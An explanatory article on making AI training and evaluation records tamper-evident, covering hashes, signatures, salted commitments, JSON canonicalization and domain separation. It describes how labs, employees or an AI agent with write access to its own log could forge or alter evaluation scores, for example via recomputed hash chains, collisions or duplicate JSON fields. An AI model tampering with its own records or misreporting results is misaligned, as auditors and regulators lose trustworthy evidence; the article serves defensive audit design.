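# Tamper-evident records of AI training and evaluation

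## The records and who might want to change them

A tamper-evident record of AI training or evaluation is an account of how someone built or tested an AI model, stored so that people who did not write it can detect later changes. Ordinary digital files don't reliably reveal such changes. A cell that has always held 0.71 looks the same as one that held 0.62 until last week, and anyone with enough access can reset the file's "last modified" date. Engineers make changes detectable with cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint; rules that specify which bytes represent a given piece of data; manifests, which list many files together with their fingerprints; and explicit version identifiers for models, data and code.

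A *record* is the stored account of one evaluation or training step, including its settings, outputs and results. The *operator*, usually the lab that built the model, produces the records and runs the log that holds them. A *verifier* is anyone who checks the records without having to trust the operator.

### What counts as evidence, and who relies on it

Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 test questions correctly, and the lab records that total and the score, 0.62. Some weeks later, someone wants to change the record to 142 correct, or 0.71, perhaps because the sales team promised a customer at least 0.70. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, someone might instead want to lower the score. A tired person could also change 124 to 142 by accident, by swapping the last two digits while typing.

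The total is only part of the evidence. The transcript contains every question the lab sent to the model and every answer that came back. The configuration lists the settings of the run, such as the instructions the model received and the number of attempts it had at each question. The dataset holds the questions and their reference answers. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the training logs record how the developer arrived at them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists further options for what auditors might see, including incident records, internal test outputs, monitoring systems and code.

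The layers partly check one another. If a forger changes only the total, anyone with the transcript can detect it by counting the 124 correct answers. But if the forger also changes the marks on 18 answers from wrong to right, all the sums in the record agree. The forger could instead delete 25 of the 76 questions that the model got wrong, because 124 correct out of 175 also rounds to 0.71, and this requires no change to the remaining answers.

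Many people outside the lab have a stake in which number is the original. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the audited company, and the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the first, so for now even a competent outside auditor works largely from files the company made.

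The quality of those files therefore limits the quality of the audit, however independent the auditor is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives an audit the lowest of several separate grades, including one for the auditor's independence and one for the evidence. Records that pass every check earn 3 for evidence. Unsigned logs from the provider earn 1, so an audit that relies on them cannot score above 1, even if a regulator conducts it.

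Customers ask for evidence too. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging tool for AI agents, says in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) that vendors adopt checkable logs because doing so closes deals, and that insurers have begun to ask for them. Kuan has an interest in saying so because he plans to fund the work with a paid service, and by his own account most adopters so far are engineers trying the tool out. The demand is older in medicine and finance. Kao (2026) points out in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that regulators and the review boards that oversee clinical research want records they can inspect months or years later, which leaves a long time for somebody to edit them.

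Government investigators can compel a company to hand over records. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Such demands help the government gather evidence before possible litigation. On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC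 probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, list METR, a research organisation that tests other companies' models, among the inquiry's subjects, so an outside evaluator's records can come under the same scrutiny as a developer's.

The FTC's stated concern is consumer protection, not doctored files. But an investigator who receives a score of 0.71 in response to such a demand needs a way to check whether the file contained that score on the day of the test. A court that later admits the file as evidence will face the same question.

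### What "tamper-evident" means

A record is *tamper-evident* if a verifier who carries out a specified check will discover any change made after a specified moment by someone who controlled no more than a specified set of things. All three specifications matter, because a system can reveal changes made by a burglar but not those made by its own administrator, and readers can't tell this from the term "tamper-evident" alone.

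*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), the classic treatment, assumes that the party keeping the log is untrusted. That party must be able to prove on demand that a given entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The proofs do nothing unless someone demands them. A party that knows nobody will ever audit a certain entry can alter it freely, and by the paper's definition the log is then not tamper-evident, whatever cryptography it uses.

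None of this makes a record tamper-proof, which would mean that nobody could alter it. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest party from altering or destroying digital records in its own custody. *Tamper resistant*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a more modest term for a process that makes alteration difficult, costly or both. A tamper-evident record can still be easy to alter. The employee can still type 142 over 124 in a second, but somebody can detect the change.

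A tamper-evident record can still be false. Suppose a bug in the scoring software marks 18 wrong answers as right before the lab stores anything. The record then shows 142 from the start, and every check passes because nobody changes it afterwards. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes a logging library for AI-assisted work, explicitly assumes that the operator records events honestly at the time. The library checks only whether the record has changed since then.

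Definitions of tamper-evidence differ on whether records must reveal missing entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a definition that requires a tamper-evident trail to expose gaps as well as edits and deletions. This is hard to achieve, because a verifier can spot a gap only where something, such as a running number, shows that an entry should exist. A lab that runs a test five times and logs only one run leaves no gap to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for AI systems in which the auditor checks a system's records separately for integrity and completeness, because the audited organisation produced them.

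Records also go missing by accident. The same *Separation of Duties* paper measured how many records are lost when several programs write to one log at once. The log silently lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A digest computed over the surviving entries would still match them, so it would not reveal the loss.

### Who could change 124 to 142

It helps to sort adversaries by what they control, since motives are hard to establish and access usually is not.

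An outsider controls little, perhaps only a public download page or the network between the lab and a reader. They can swap the results file that a customer receives but cannot reach the lab's own copy. An outsider who breaks in has whatever access the break-in gave them, and from then on counts as an insider for the purpose of checking records.

The employee with access to the database is harder to guard against, because they can rewrite the total, the 18 marks and anything else stored there, including any fingerprint. But the employee may well lack the lab's signing key, and cannot change copies that other people keep.

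The operator controls the database, the keys, the software that writes the records, and often the tool that outsiders use to check them. Many designs explicitly do not defend against an adversary with this much control. For example, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System (2026)* proposes signed receipts for decisions that AI systems make under a policy, but states that it offers no defence against someone who replaces code, keys, logs and verifier settings together. This limit is reasonable for a lab that wants to catch its own rogue staff, but not for a regulator, who cannot assume that the lab is honest.

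An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through software tools, could also tamper with records if it can write to its own log. Most agents keep a plain log file that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

Any adversary has only a few ways to tamper with a log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging design for agents, lists four: edit an entry, delete entries, reorder them, or show different histories to different verifiers. Editing and deleting are covered above. Reordering would help a lab whose early model scored 0.71 and whose final model scored 0.62, because swapping the two entries makes the final model look better. Showing different histories means sending 142 to the customer and 124 to the regulator, each with a log that looks sound on its own. *Agent Flight Recorder* also states that once an adversary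 has taken over the machine that writes the log, new entries can't be trusted, and cryptography can protect at most the history from before the takeover.

### Hashes, signatures, and a digest in the wrong place

A *cryptographic hash function* takes any sequence of bytes, from a single word to a terabyte of weights, and returns a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, the function that Nakrani's library uses, returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a digest with no recognisable relation to the old one. It is generally infeasible to recover an unknown input from its digest or, if the function is sound, to find two different inputs with the same digest. Let H be the function and R the record that reads 124, with digest h1 = H(R). The record R′, which reads 142, has a different digest, h2 = H(R′). The function uses no secret,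 so anyone who has R can compute h1.

To make a *digital signature*, the signer generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The signer computes the signature, a short string of data, from the private key and a message (in practice, usually the message's digest). Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message and that the holder of the private key made it. Kao combines hashes and signatures by hashing each part of an event, such as its inputs, outputs and settings, and then signing the list of digests. He proves that an attacker can produce valid evidence for an event the operator never signed only by finding two inputs with the same digest or by forging a signature. The attacker in the proof can request any number of genuine signatures but never holds the private key. The proof therefore covers outsiders and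 often employees, but not the operator, who holds the key and can sign a false record.

In the simplest arrangement, the lab stores h1 in the database next to R. The employee edits R into R′, runs the public hash function on it to get h2, and replaces h1 with h2. A verifier who later downloads both computes the digest of R′, finds that it matches the stored h2, and accepts the record. The hash function worked correctly, but the check missed the edit because the employee had written both the record and the digest.

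Storing more digests in the same place does not help against someone who controls the storage. Nakrani's library includes in each log entry the digest of the one before, and its check caught every change in 2,000 trials of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries. But Nakrani concedes that a person with control of the storage could recompute the entire chain after an edit, and that the library alone would not expose this. Rebuilding a log of 100,000 events would take roughly four seconds at the recording speed measured for a log of that size, about 39 microseconds per event.

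If the lab signs h1 and keeps the private key away from the database, the employee can easily compute h2 but cannot produce a valid signature on it. The verifier must get the public key from somewhere other than that database, or the employee could replace the key as well. The only defense against the operator is to keep h1 somewhere the operator cannot change it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents that help write genomes, acknowledges this limit. One administrator controls both its log and its verifier, so its checks catch accidents and unprivileged edits, but catching a privileged rewrite would require publishing the latest digest to a second party. The release includes a connection for doing so but does not run such a service.

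The second party can be as simple as a customer who wrote down h1 on the day of the test or an outside witness who countersigned it. Either can compute the digest of the file now on offer, get h2, and know that the file has changed. This check detects only edits made after the lab sent out h1. It also shows only that the bytes differ, so the result is the same whether the lab openly corrected a typing error or invented 18 right answers.

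## What a matching hash shows

Suppose the customer who wrote down h1 on the day of the test hashes the lab's file a year later and gets h1 again. This doesn't strictly prove that nobody has changed the file. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, and there are far more possible files, so some different files must share a digest. The customer is relying on how hard it is to find another file with digest h1, which depends on what the forger is free to choose.

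### What a forger has to find

NIST's *Hash Functions* defines three properties. *Preimage resistance* means that someone who has only a randomly chosen digest cannot feasibly find an input that produces it. *Second-preimage resistance* means that someone who has one input cannot feasibly find a different input with the same digest. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest.

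Against a sound hash function, an attacker can do little better than try one input after another. With a 256-bit digest, each try matches a given target with probability 1 in 2^256, so finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about 2^256 tries. Finding a collision takes only about 2^128, because any two inputs may match each other. A set of k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 2^128 inputs form about 2^255 pairs. Even 2^128 tries would take a billion machines, each trying a billion inputs a second, about eleven trillion years.

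According to NIST, SHA-256's second-preimage strength is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. The strength falls with length because a long input gives the attacker many intermediate values to match. A 1.4-terabyte file of weights has about 22 billion blocks, so an attack takes about 2^222 operations instead of 2^256, which makes no practical difference.

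An employee may want to replace 124 with 142 after the customer has received h1. The original record already exists, so the employee needs a second preimage, which here means a record that reads 142 and has digest h1. They can add spaces or reword a comment to try again, but each try has the same 1 in 2^256 chance of matching.

Before giving out any digest, the operator can write one record that reads 124 and another that reads 142, then vary harmless details in both until a version of one has the same digest as a version of the other. It sends the customer that digest and later produces whichever record it prefers. This requires only a collision, and a signature on the shared digest is valid for both records. Anyone who chooses content before it is hashed can do the same, including an employee who writes the original record or a contractor who supplies the test questions. Records that must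 be secure against the people who wrote their content therefore depend on collision resistance.

All these figures assume that the verifier compares the whole digest, but people often compare only the first eight characters by eye. In the usual hexadecimal notation, eight characters carry 32 bits. A forger therefore needs about 4.3 billion tries to produce a file whose digest begins with the same eight characters as a given digest, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Producing two files whose digests share their first eight characters takes only about 65,000 tries.

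### MD5, SHA-1 and the systems that still use them

Attackers can find collisions in a flawed hash function much faster than by trial and error. Collisions in MD5, a function from the early 1990s, have been practical to find since 2004, according to *Another nail in the coffin for aging hashing algorithm*.

SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision, meaning two files with the same digest, should take about 2^80 tries. Researchers described a faster attack in theory in 2005, and in 2017 a Google team produced two PDF files that collide. Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It* puts the cost of the 2017 attack at $110,000 in rented computing. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, cut the work to 2^61.2 operations and the cost to about $11,000.

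Leurent and Peyrin could also produce a *chosen-prefix* collision for about $45,000. The attacker chooses two different beginnings, P and P′, and computes endings M and M′ such that H(P‖M) = H(P′‖M′), where ‖ joins two pieces of data. This is much harder than producing a collision between files with the same beginning, but much more useful to a dishonest operator, because P can be the record containing 124 and P′ the one containing 142. Leurent and Peyrin applied the method to PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages. An attacker could take a signature certifying one person's key and attach it to another key to impersonate someone.

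The computed endings are meaningless bytes, so the forger needs somewhere to hide them. This is easier in a PDF, a compressed archive or a file of weights, where nobody reads the bytes one by one, than in a short text record with fixed fields, which has little room for them.

Second preimages are still impractical for both MD5 and SHA-1. NIST rates SHA-1 at fewer than 80 bits of security against collisions but 160 bits against preimages. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the preimage attack on full MD5 in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, but it remains far too slow to run.

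An MD5 checksum on an old dataset's download page still reveals a damaged download or a swap by someone who had no part in making the dataset. It cannot rule out a swap by the dataset's makers, who could have prepared a harmless version and a doctored one with the same checksum. A lab that tests on such a dataset can hash its own copy with SHA-256 and put that digest in the record. This takes seconds for most datasets, and the digest distinguishes the two versions from then on.

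The same weakness affects Git, the version-control system that most software projects use. Labs commonly identify an evaluation's code by its Git commit, or saved version. Git stores each file under the digest of its content, and each commit includes the digest of the one before, so the latest digest fixes the whole history. Git has used SHA-1 for this since 2005. Its developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, but they have no plan to retire the SHA-1 format in existing ones. Corbet (2025) reported in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* that they were aiming to release version 3.0 in 2026, but they had not released it by the start of October 2026.

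Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, expects the change to be a great burden on everyone for almost no practical value. As far as he knows, no two files in Git have ever collided by accident. To exploit a deliberate collision, an attacker must first get people to trust a harmless file and then replace it with a malicious one with the same hash. Git's developers have also added protections against the known attacks. This argument is reasonable for a project whose main threat is outsiders, but it is weaker for evaluation records, where the person under suspicion may have written the code and a lab can easily store a SHA-256 digest of the source files next to the commit's identifier.

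### SHA-256, SHA-3 and BLAKE3 in 2026

SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for collisions stood at 31 steps for 12 years until February, when *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first practical attack on 35 steps. Four days later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps of SHA-256 (the 39 in the title applies to SHA-512).

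That is more progress in five months than in the decade before, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of steps. The June attack takes 2^58.1 operations for 36 steps, which is feasible for a well-funded team, but 2^104.3 for 38 steps, which is infeasible for anyone. At 39 steps, the method gave no effective attack on SHA-256. Guo and colleagues extended preimage attacks, which are purely theoretical, from 45 steps to 47.

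SHA-3, a newer NIST standard with a different design, runs for 24 rounds. Yan, Bao and Li (2026), in *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks*, are still working on attacks against a five-round version. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, used AI agents to find a collision in a six-round version of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, solving a public challenge that had been open since 2011. The language models cost less than $1,000 for all thirteen results in the paper, not counting the computing needed for the attacks. But the challenge version is an easier target than SHA3-256. It has a 160-bit digest and a 160-bit capacity (the part of the internal state that input never enters directly), while SHA3-256 has a 512-bit capacity and four times as many rounds.

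BLAKE3 is a fast hash function that some tools use for large files, and no 2026 result threatens it. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), Jean-Philippe Aumasson, one of BLAKE3's designers, argues that language models will not break it or any other established design of its kind. In his view, these functions have no mathematical structure to exploit, and thousands of hours of expert attack have mostly confirmed that versions with fewer rounds are easier to break. He was responding to Anthropic's July announcement of attacks found by its model Claude Mythos, which also made limited improvements to attacks on SHA-1, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*.

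Aumasson has an interest in BLAKE3's reputation, and he wrote before the Keccak result. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. The team tested five language models on a wide range of ciphers, signatures and hash functions, and each model broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which the team had found no published practical attack. The hash functions tested were losing entries in the competition that chose SHA-3, so the test did not include SHA-3.

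As of December 2026, all three functions remain safe for records, but a record may have to last for decades. A lab can prepare by keeping the content and storing the function's name with every digest. It can then rehash everything with a replacement before collisions in the old function become practical to find.

### Hashing a very large file

SHA-256 works through a file in order, 64 bytes at a time, and must finish each block before starting the next. It can therefore hash a file much larger than the computer's memory, but extra processor cores don't make it faster. If one core hashes 2 gigabytes a second, a 1.4-terabyte file takes 700 seconds, or nearly twelve minutes. Real speeds vary with the processor and the hash function.

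To use more cores, software cuts the file into chunks, hashes each chunk separately, and then hashes the list of chunk digests in order. Sixteen cores at the same speed need 700 / 16 seconds, or about 44, but the drives must supply 32 gigabytes a second. If they deliver only 7, the job takes 200 seconds. With chunks of one gigabyte, the list has 1,400 digests of 32 bytes each, or 44,800 bytes, and hashing it takes almost no time. A verifier who has the list can also find out which gigabyte changed and download only that one again.

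The final digest differs from the file's plain SHA-256 digest and depends on the chunk size. The record therefore has to state the method and the chunk size, because a verifier who uses different ones will get a mismatch even if the file hasn't changed.

A careless design also creates a false match. The 44,800-byte list is itself a file, and its plain SHA-256 digest equals the final digest of the 1.4-terabyte file, so two different files have the same recorded digest even though nobody has broken SHA-256. Designers prevent this by adding different markers to chunks and lists before hashing them. BLAKE3 has chunking built in. *The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (2024), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has since expired, attributes BLAKE3's speed partly to this tree-based mode and partly to fewer rounds. Logs use the same arrangement, called a Merkle tree, to prove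 that they contain a particular entry.

### Commitments and salts

A lab may want to lock in a result today and reveal it later, perhaps only to a regulator. It can publish a digest of the result as a *commitment*, which should hide the result until the lab chooses to reveal it and prevent the lab from changing it in the meantime.

Hashing a score by itself doesn't hide it. A test of 200 questions has only 201 possible totals, from 0 to 200, so a competitor can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. NIST defines preimage resistance for a randomly chosen digest, so this property gives no protection when the input comes from a short list, such as scores, dates or pass marks.

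The remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the lab hashes together with the content. The lab draws a 256-bit salt s and publishes c = H(s‖124). To open the commitment, it reveals s and 124, and the verifier recomputes c. A competitor without s would have to search through 2^256 possible salts for each of the 201 scores. The lab must keep s secret until the opening, unlike password salts, which websites commonly store beside the hashes, and if it loses s, it can never open c. It also needs a new salt for every commitment, because a competitor who learned a shared salt could guess the contents of the other commitments that used it.

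To open c as 142 instead, the lab would need another salt s′ with H(s′‖142) = c. Since the lab chooses both salts, this means finding a collision, which takes about 2^128 tries. The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise, a salt ending in the character 1 followed by the score 24 forms the same bytes as a salt one character shorter followed by 124, and the lab could open the commitment as either score without finding a collision.

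A salt also doesn't stop the lab from publishing 201 commitments, one for each possible score, and later opening the one it likes best. To catch this, the verifier has to know how many commitments the lab made for the test and ask the lab to open them all.

### Deleting the content and keeping the digest

Commitments also help when a lab must both keep evidence and delete data. A transcript might contain personal details that someone has a legal right to have erased, or questions that a publisher has withdrawn. If the log contains the text, deleting that text makes the log fail its own checks. The lab can instead put only a salted digest in the log and keep the text and the salt in ordinary storage, where it can delete both without changing the log.

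Suppose the lab commits to each of the 200 marked answers separately and later has to delete one. A verifier can still check the other 199 and confirm that the log has an entry for the deleted answer in its original place. If 123 of the remaining answers are correct, the reported total of 124 is right only if the deleted answer was also correct, and the verifier has to trust the lab about that. If the lab had hashed the whole transcript as one file, deleting one answer would have made all 200 impossible to check.

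The lab has to delete the salt along with the text. Otherwise anyone who obtains the salt can test guesses against the remaining digest, and could find a telephone number, for example, in relatively few guesses. Once the salt is deleted, someone who kept a copy of the text can no longer prove that it belongs to the log, unless they also kept the salt. Whether keeping the digest after deleting the salt complies with a particular privacy law is a legal question. A lab could also delete an embarrassing transcript and cite privacy, and the log would look the same as after a genuine request. If the lab logs who requested each deletion and why, an investigator at least has something to follow up.

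### When equal or unequal digests mislead

Two files can hold the same model but have different digests if one stores the layers in a different order or includes a creation date. The same is true of two files that hold the same table of results with different spacing. A verifier who finds a mismatch therefore needs the files themselves to learn whether anything of substance has changed.

If the hash function is sound, equal digests show that two files contain the same bytes. They don't show whether 124 was ever the true score. They also don't show that the party who published the digest has the file, since anyone can copy a digest from a web page. A verifier can test whether the party has the file by sending a fresh random number and asking for the digest of that number followed by the file, but the verifier needs a copy of the file to check the answer.

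## Turning a record into one fixed sequence of bytes

Suppose the lab's *evaluation harness*, the software that sends test items to the model, collects its answers and scores them, saves a result as JSON, a text format in which most programs exchange data as named fields:

```
{"correct":124,"total":200,"score":0.62}
```

The customer notes the digest of this file, h1. Months later the lab moves its results to another database, which exports the fields in a different order:

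```
{"score":0.62,"correct":124,"total":200}
```

The digest of this version is h3. If the database also writes the score as 0.620, the digest is h4. The result is unchanged, but the customer's check fails both times. Adding spaces or writing a character as its numeric code also makes the check fail. According to *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019), a guide from the security consultancy Latacora, a JSON object has infinitely many equal versions that differ in their bytes.

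A lab can keep the original bytes permanently and hash only those, or it can agree with its verifiers on rules that convert every version of the record to the same bytes, its *canonical form*, and hash that. The digest of a canonical form is computed from the converted bytes rather than the original file, so it can't be used to detect differences that the conversion removes.

### The rules of the JSON Canonicalization Scheme

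*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out the best-known rules for turning JSON data into one fixed sequence of bytes. It was published in 2020 as RFC 8785. The RFC series includes internet standards, but this document is only informational. JCS follows the way JavaScript writes JSON, so web browsers already contain most of the necessary code.

JCS first restricts the input. No object may contain the same field name twice, all text must be valid Unicode (the system that assigns a number to every character), and every number must fit a *double*, the 64-bit format in which most programs store fractions. A double holds about 16 significant digits.

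The program then writes the data out again with no spaces or line breaks between the elements. Most characters appear as themselves. Quotation marks and backslashes get a backslash in front, and control characters such as line feeds get a short code. Numbers follow JavaScript's method, which uses the fewest digits that still identify the double, so 0.620 becomes 0.62. Very large and very small numbers appear as powers of ten. The RFC includes a sample object that covers these cases:

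| Item in the sample | As written | After JCS |
|---|---|---|
| Long decimal | `333333333.33333329` | `333333333.3333333` |
| Large number | `1E30` | `1e+30` |
| Trailing zero | `4.50` | `4.5` |
| Small power of ten | `2e-3` | `0.002` |
| Very small number | `0.000000000000000000000000001` | `1e-27` |
| Euro sign | `\u20ac` | `€` |
| Control character | `\u000F` | `\u000f` |
| Line feed | `\u000a` | `\n` |
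| Letter B | `\u0042` | `B` |
| Quotation mark | `\u0022` | `\"` |
| Slash | `\/` | `/` |

The sample's fields are originally in the order `numbers`, `string`, `literals`. JCS sorts them into `literals`, `numbers`, `string`. It sorts the fields of nested objects the same way, but keeps list items in their original order. It then encodes the text in UTF-8, the usual way of writing Unicode as bytes. The result is 118 bytes long, beginning 7b 22 6c, and the RFC prints all the bytes so that programmers can compare their own output with them.

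These rules turn all three versions of the evaluation record into `{"correct":124,"score":0.62,"total":200}`, so all three have the same digest, h5. The customer should therefore have noted h5, not h1.

Sorting needs a precise definition once field names go beyond English letters. JCS compares names in UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript, Java and .NET use internally, which writes most characters as one 16-bit unit and emoji as two. The RFC's sorting test includes a grinning-face emoji, whose Unicode number, or *code point*, is 1F600 in hexadecimal, and a Hebrew letter with code point FB33. UTF-16 writes the emoji as D83D followed by DE00, so the emoji comes first because D83D is smaller than FB33. A program that compares code points puts the Hebrew letter first, because FB33 is smaller than 1F600, and so does a program that compares UTF-8 bytes.

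Python's built-in sorting compares code points, so a developer who relies on it gets the wrong digest for this test. Rundgren and colleagues observe that field names rarely contain anything outside basic English characters. A faulty canonicalizer can therefore work for years, until a lab uses the category names from a multilingual benchmark as field names.

### False alarms and missed changes

Canonicalization can cause a false alarm, where records that mean the same thing get different digests, or a missed change, where records that differ get the same digest. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and if they are frequent, a dishonest lab can more easily dismiss a real edit found by a customer as another false alarm. A missed change is worse because the check passes. It can happen even if SHA-256 has no weakness, because canonicalization has made the two records identical before they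 are hashed.

Changes to large whole numbers can go undetected. Doubles can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (9007199254740992), but only some above it. The first they can't represent is 9007199254740993, which a typical parser (the part of a program that reads JSON text into memory) rounds to 9007199254740992. If a record identifies its dataset by a 64-bit number, someone can change one of these values to the other without changing the digest. JCS formally excludes 9007199254740993 because a double can't represent it, but the parser has usually rounded it before the canonicalizer runs, so no error appears. The RFC's remedy is to put such numbers in quotation marks, which makes them text.

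Repeated field names are more useful to a forger. Suppose the employee with database access changes the record to:

```
{"correct":142,"correct":124,"score":0.71,"score":0.62,"total":200}
```

Some parsers keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last. If the verifier's tool keeps the last, it passes 124 and 0.62 to the canonicalizer, gets h5 and accepts the file. If a customer's dashboard keeps the first, it displays 142 and 0.71. The canonicalizer can't detect the repeated fields because the parser has already dropped the extras, so the verifier's tool has to look for repeated names in the original text.

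Signature systems for XML, an older data format, have had the same sort of disagreement. Latacora describes a flaw that Kelby Ludwig found in nearly every implementation of SAML, a standard for logging in to many services with one account. A signed user name could consist of somebody else's address, followed by an empty comment and the attacker's domain. The signature check removed the comment and approved the whole name. The login code read only the part before the comment, so it logged the attacker in as the other person.

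Accented letters tend to produce false alarms because Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. Both look the same on screen, but their UTF-8 bytes are c3 a9 and 65 cc 81. *Normalisation* converts such variants to a single form, and JCS deliberately leaves it out. According to CBOR Book's *Determinism*, schemes that omit this step do so because it is complex and can lose information. In AI evaluation, the two forms of é usually reach a language model as different tokens, the pieces of text it processes. A lab that tests on one form and publishes the other has therefore published a slightly different test, and normalisation would hide the difference.

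Software can also cause false alarms by reformatting values automatically. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a program that reads the time 2019-01-28T07:45:10Z into a date object and writes it back with .000 added to the seconds. JCS treats the time as ordinary text, so the digest changes. The program has to keep the original text and convert only a copy.

Order matters in some lists but not in others. A harness that runs 200 questions in parallel may save the answers in the order they arrive, so two exports of the same answers can have different digests. The lab can prevent this by sorting the answers by question number. But if JCS sorted every list, it would destroy meaningful order, such as the order of messages in a conversation or of the scores that a lab's early and final models achieved.

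If the harness skips every question in a category, the score for that category is zero divided by zero, which doubles represent as NaN ("not a number"). JSON has no way to write NaN, and JCS requires the program to stop with an error. Python's standard library writes NaN anyway, which many other parsers reject, while JavaScript's built-in JSON function writes `null`. The sample code in the RFC uses the JavaScript function and leaves out error handling, so a lab that copied it would silently record a failed calculation as `null`. Omitting the score and stating the reason in a text field is safer.

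Even then the lab has to decide whether to leave the field out or set it to `null`, because the two give different digests. In *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026), an individual proposal for records of AI runs, one version of the format requires a particular field to be absent, and the next requires it to be present even when its value is `null`.

Scores that verifiers recalculate may also fail to match the record. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, points out that floating-point calculations often give slightly different results on different platforms. Dividing 124 by 200 is safe, but an average over 40 categories may differ in its last digit if another program adds the categories in a different order, and no canonicalizer can fix that. If the record contains the counts of right answers and questions, a verifier can compare those whole numbers and treat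 the average as a convenience.

No single set of rules suits every record. A canonicalizer that leaves the digits of numbers alone would preserve the final 3 in 9007199254740993, but it would also give 0.62 and 0.620 different digests. Neil (2024) argues that a canonicalizer should only reproduce the bytes that the signer signed, and that deciding whether the values make sense is a separate job. Two programs that accept different values can then still get the same result when they check a signature. This separation is sensible, but the repeated `correct` field shows that somebody must also check the values before the evidence disappears.

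### Tags that keep different kinds of record apart

A program can also turn two different records into the same bytes if it joins their parts without marking where each one ends, just as a salt of variable length can run into the score after it. The first version of Amazon's cloud system for signing requests had this flaw because it joined field names and values without separators. In Latacora's illustration, an attacker wants to set an option called `Unsafe` to `true` but can only persuade someone to sign a request containing a harmless name. The attacker picks a name that ends in `Unsafetrue`, and the signature is also valid for a request with a shorter name and `Unsafe` set to `true`. Flickr had the same bug. Writing the length of each part in front of it prevents this, and so do JSON's quotation marks and commas, as long as the program escapes any quotation marks in the data.

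Two kinds of record with the same fields can produce the same bytes, even when the fields are joined carefully. FOKS's *Signing data structures the right way* (2026) gives an example from key management, in which one message announces the current state of a log, another cancels a key, and both contain a time and a hash. An attacker can take a valid signature on the announcement and attach it to a cancellation with the same bytes, so that the signer appears to have cancelled a key. An evaluation lab could have the same problem if its signed records for "we received this result" and "we approved this result" each consist of a date and a digest.

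The remedy is *domain separation*, which means putting a fixed tag for the record's type in front of the bytes before hashing or signing them. FOKS gives each type a random 64-bit tag and never transmits it, because the signer's and verifier's software already contain it. Merkle trees use prefixes for the same purpose.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) combines tags with strict input checks in an experimental protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems. The verifier starts from the raw bytes and rejects repeated field names at every level before a parser can discard one of them. It also rejects a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some editors put at the start of a file. It then parses the text, checks that the record has the permitted fields and applies JCS.

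A record can't contain its own digest when the program computes that digest, so AIREP first removes the fields for the digest and the signature. It keeps the field with the previous record's digest, which links the records into a chain. For a record of a decision, with B standing for what remains, the calculation is:

```
SHA-256( "AIREP/0.2/hash/decision" ‖ line feed ‖ JCS(B) )
```

The tag can also end in `control` for the instruction that carries out the decision, `execution` for the action itself, or `effect` for its observed result. The verifier picks the tag from the version and type in the record and doesn't try the others if the digest doesn't match. Signatures have their own tag, with `sig` instead of `hash`, so nobody can pass off one calculation as the other.

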